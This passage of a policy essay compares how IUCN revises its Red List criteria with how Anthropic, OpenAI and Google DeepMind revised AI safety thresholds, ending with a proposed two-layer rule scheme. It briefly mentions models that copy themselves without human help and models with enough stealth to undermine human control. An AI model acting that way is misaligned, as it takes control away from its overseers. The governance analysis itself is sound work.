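1. There is a causal reason to expect the new measure to be related to extinction within 10 to 100 years, and data show that it is.
2. The data come from something other than the species' Red List categories. A measure that disagrees with the categories could be better or worse than they are, and one that agrees closely adds little, unless it is easier to use.
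3. The proposal accounts for safe species that it would wrongly list as well as threatened ones that it would miss.
4. Tests on past or simulated extinctions show that the new measure reduces uncertainty or moves some species to a higher category. Otherwise it adds nothing, because a species already gets the highest category for which it qualifies.
5. The measure could in principle apply to most kinds of species, apart from microorganisms, and is practical for several groups.
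6. Each threatened category continues to represent roughly the same level of risk, so that people can follow trends over time.

Some biologists want to add criteria based on genetic diversity, and their proposals illustrate how the conditions might apply. There is a causal reason to consider genetic diversity, since low diversity can make extinction more likely. But the standard measures of diversity seem to track extinction risk mainly in very small populations, near the thresholds in criterion D. A genetic criterion would therefore mostly cover species that assessors can already list, and would have trouble meeting the fourth condition. Other genetic measures might reveal dangers that take more than a century to develop, beyond the period the Red List covers.

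As far as Akçakaya and colleagues know, no major change proposed in the scientific literature meets all six conditions.

Conditions this demanding could also entrench a flawed standard. Experts chose the thresholds for criterion B largely by trial and error, so any replacement would need evidence that IUCN didn't require for the originals. A proposal that would only remove false alarms is harder to get accepted than one that would find more threatened species, because it moves no species to a higher category and must qualify by reducing uncertainty. If every category overstated the risk, correcting the error would reclassify a great many species and change the risk each category represents. Both effects would count against the correction under the sixth condition.

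The worry is reasonable but has limits. Researchers have since tested the criteria on past and simulated extinctions, so the existing rules now have some of the support that a new one would need. The sixth condition also allows large shifts if they are carefully evaluated. It would still be better for people outside the Red List to judge whether a proposal meets the conditions, since most of the people who wrote the conditions help run the system.

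### Why few published methods reach assessors

A low rate of adoption can have causes other than IUCN resisting good ideas. Cazalis and colleagues reviewed 98 studies, published between 2001 and June 2021, that used models or automated calculations to predict extinction risk or identify what it depends on. They found that most had remained research exercises. Few of these studies proposed to change the criteria, so the six conditions can't explain why assessors didn't use most of them.

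The main reasons were more practical. In 73 of the studies, researchers looked for statistical links between Red List categories and facts such as body size, without applying the criteria. Such a model may correctly predict that a lizard is Endangered, but the assessor still needs an estimate of population decline or range size to justify the listing. Other methods misapplied the criteria, needed data that nobody had, or required programming skills that many volunteers lack. Researchers also tend to prefer sophisticated new models, which are easier to publish, but an assessor may only want to know how much forest a species has lost.

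Assessors do adopt tools that fit their work. GeoCAT, an easy-to-use program that calculates a species' range size from records of where it lives, had been cited in 8,921 assessments by June 2021. Cazalis and colleagues recommend that researchers involve Red List staff early and build simple online tools. An AI developer that wants outsiders to improve its tests could follow the same advice and publish the exact form it needs the results in.

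### Nine versions of one AI policy

Anthropic has revised its rules much more often. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026, and five of them took effect in less than five months. The company usually gives its reasons, so readers can follow a threshold from one wording to the next.

The threshold for automated AI research began as a guess. Anthropic (2023) suggested that its fourth safety level, which it had not yet defined, might cover a model whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". Anthropic also warned that its ideas about this level would probably change.

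In October 2024 Anthropic adopted its first actual threshold, because AI could begin to advance faster than anyone could evaluate it. A model would cross the threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic measured acceleration using effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in methods. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of such growth in a single year would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

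In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two, to clarify which abilities needed more than its ASL-3 safeguards. Automating an entry-level researcher's work became "AI R&D-4", and dramatic acceleration became "AI R&D-5". In 2024 the company had expected the combined threshold to require protection against theft by states, especially for dramatic acceleration. But in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, along with a written case about the risk from misaligned models.

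Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the entry-level researcher from the threshold. A model now crossed it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI would improve twice as fast or that researchers would become twice as productive. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

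Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that the company meant progress in AI's abilities. It also added a second way to cross the threshold, which was for AI to become able to replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost. Progress now had to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, instead of twice as fast as in 2018–2024. Anthropic called these updates minor on its website. It used similar words in the policy's change log but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

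Under the April wording, AI progress that was steady or slowing down could count as a doubling if it would have been far slower without AI's help. In the July version, Anthropic decided that it shouldn't, because such a trend might continue without speeding up. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest pace that developers sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. The company wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

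In October 2024, Anthropic weakened its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Under the 2023 policy, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it succeeded at half of the tasks on a list. The company replaced this rule with a checkpoint based on software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, it would get further tests and Anthropic would speed up its work on safeguards, but the model would no longer automatically need them.

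Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the danger. It later concluded that abilities at that level didn't need ASL-3 safeguards. None of the four thresholds in the July 2026 policy is specifically about replication.

### Dangers that companies add or remove

A company can also change which dangers its tiers cover. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In the same announcement, it listed the five conditions for giving a danger its own tiers but didn't say which ones persuasion failed to meet.

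Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, covering models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no threshold for persuasion because Anthropic thought the ability was "not yet sufficiently understood".

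The three companies were looking at much the same technology in the same year. Someone judging the danger by their lists could conclude that persuasion became less of a threat in April and more of one in September, even though only the companies' opinions about what to track had changed. OpenAI later brought manipulation back in a separate document for European regulators but not in its main framework, so the main framework's record on persuasion stops in April 2025.

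The two Tracked Capability Levels that Google DeepMind added in April 2026 disrupt comparisons over time less. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is almost the same as the Critical Capability Level above it, but refers to "significant" harm instead of "severe" harm. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that they might undermine human control. A model that was below a Critical Capability Level before the change is still below it, so the old results remain valid.

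*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the new levels because the company does not make clear how significant harm differs from severe harm, or which tests would show that a model had reached the level for stealth. The same update combined misalignment and AI research into one area of risk, so readers will find it harder to follow the two separately.

### The case for revising quickly

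If Anthropic had frozen its first policy in 2023, the policy would have no threshold for automated AI research, which the company now treats as one of its four main dangers. It would also still require ASL-3 safeguards for a level of replication ability that Anthropic no longer considers dangerous enough to require them. Anthropic foresaw such problems and compared its approach to "building the airplane while flying it".

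Detailed rules about testing became outdated even sooner. The 2023 policy required tests every three months, and Anthropic found that its teams were rushing to finish the tests instead of improving them. The policy also called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, but in one area the company hadn't designed its tests to establish that margin, and it didn't know how to predict one with confidence.

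Anthropic's 2023 policy listed the tasks for testing a model's autonomy. When Anthropic replaced them with better ones, it had to report a possible breach, because one could read the policy as requiring a formal amendment first. IUCN avoids this problem by keeping methods in its guidelines.

IUCN didn't get its standard right at once either. It took ten years to get from its first numerical proposal in 1991 to the version it has kept. AI developers have had about three years, and the models they assess have changed far more in that time than species did in the 1990s.

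### The case against

Frequent revision makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the risk has changed or only the way it is measured. A company can also move a threshold just as its models approach it, and two of Anthropic's past changes could raise the suspicion that it did so.

In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security they had to provide. The earlier version of the standard had exempted only insiders working for highly sophisticated states, but the new version exempted all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main dangers at this level came from misuse by many people or from the model's own behaviour. That may be correct, but the change made the standard easier to meet shortly before the company had to meet it.

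The other case is AI R&D-4, a threshold Anthropic dropped two weeks after deciding, with some difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it. The Opus 4.6 result probably didn't cause the overhaul, since Holden Karnofsky had been arguing for it for about a year. Still, the policy no longer has a threshold for a model that can replace one junior researcher, which is much less capable than a model that can replace a whole research staff.

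Some revisions made the scheme stricter, however. Anthropic introduced its first threshold for AI research in 2024, and in April 2026 it added a second way to cross the current threshold. The July version made the threshold harder to cross, but this probably didn't affect the next Risk Report. In August the company judged that AI had not yet doubled its rate of progress, so its models would have been below the threshold under the April wording too.

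Both arguments can be right about different parts of the policy. The examples of rules that went stale are mostly about how to test a model, while the suspicious changes are about which abilities or protections count. A scheme can therefore let developers improve tests quickly and still make thresholds hard to change.

### A two-layer AI scheme

An AI developer could divide its rules as IUCN does. The arrangement below is a suggestion, and the yearly schedule is a guess at what would be practical.

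| | Standard | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Dangers covered, tiers, thresholds and required safeguards | Tests, tools, number of attempts and definitions of terms |
| When it can change | Once a year, with three months' notice | At any time |
| Who approves a change | The board, after outside review | The team responsible for testing |
| Example from Anthropic's 2026 revisions | The second comparison for the speed of progress, added in July | The April explanation that "progress" means AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity |

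Two exceptions would keep the standard from becoming dangerous. The developer could add a new danger to the standard or tighten a threshold immediately, for the same reason that IUCN moves species to higher-risk categories without delay. If a looser threshold took effect while the developer was still testing a model, the old one would still apply to that model.

The developer would also have to reclassify earlier models whenever a change to either document could move one of them to a different tier. It would publish each model's tier under both the old and new wording and record any difference as a change of rules. Analysts already correct earlier categories in this way for the Red List Index.

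An invented model can show how that might look under the successive versions of Anthropic's threshold. For simplicity, the example uses one index of AI progress throughout, although the real versions used different measures. The index rose by an average of 8 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and its fastest sustained rise before AI contributed much was 10 points a year. This year chips are scarce, and the index would have risen by only 6 points without AI's help. With the model's help, it rises by 13. The model can do all of an entry-level researcher's work but can't replace the whole staff.

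| Wording | What would cross the threshold | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, or a rise of 16 points | Over |
| March 2025 | The same two tests, as separate thresholds | Over AI R&D-4, under AI R&D-5 |
| February 2026 | A rise of 16 points | Under |
| April 2026 | Replacing the whole research staff, or a rise of 12 points | Over |
| July 2026 | Replacing the whole research staff, or a rise of 20 points | Under |

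The model and the evidence are the same in every row. If the company published only the current result, outsiders might think the model had become safer in February, more dangerous in April and safer again in July. The full table would show that only the wording had changed. Outsiders could also see that a small change in the evidence would have reversed the April result. If the index would have risen by 7 points instead of 6 without AI, the model would have needed a rise of 14 to reach the threshold and would have fallen short.

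Reclassifying is much easier for AI developers than for IUCN. Volunteers would need years to reassess more than 170,000 species, and nobody can now count the animals that were alive in 1995. A developer has far fewer models and can retest an old one if it has kept the weights. Stored weights need the same protection as those of models in use, because a thief could still exploit them. Retesting can't recover some evidence, such as how quickly AI would have advanced in a past year without AI's help, so the developer should record its estimates and the reasons for them when it makes them.

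IUCN's conditions for a major change would need adjusting for AI, because no developer can show a statistical link between a threshold and catastrophes that have never happened. A developer could, however, list the earlier models that a new threshold would move up or down and state whether the tier is still meant to represent the same level of risk. If this were required, Anthropic would have had to say, for its February 2026 overhaul, where Opus 4.6 stood under both the old and new thresholds.
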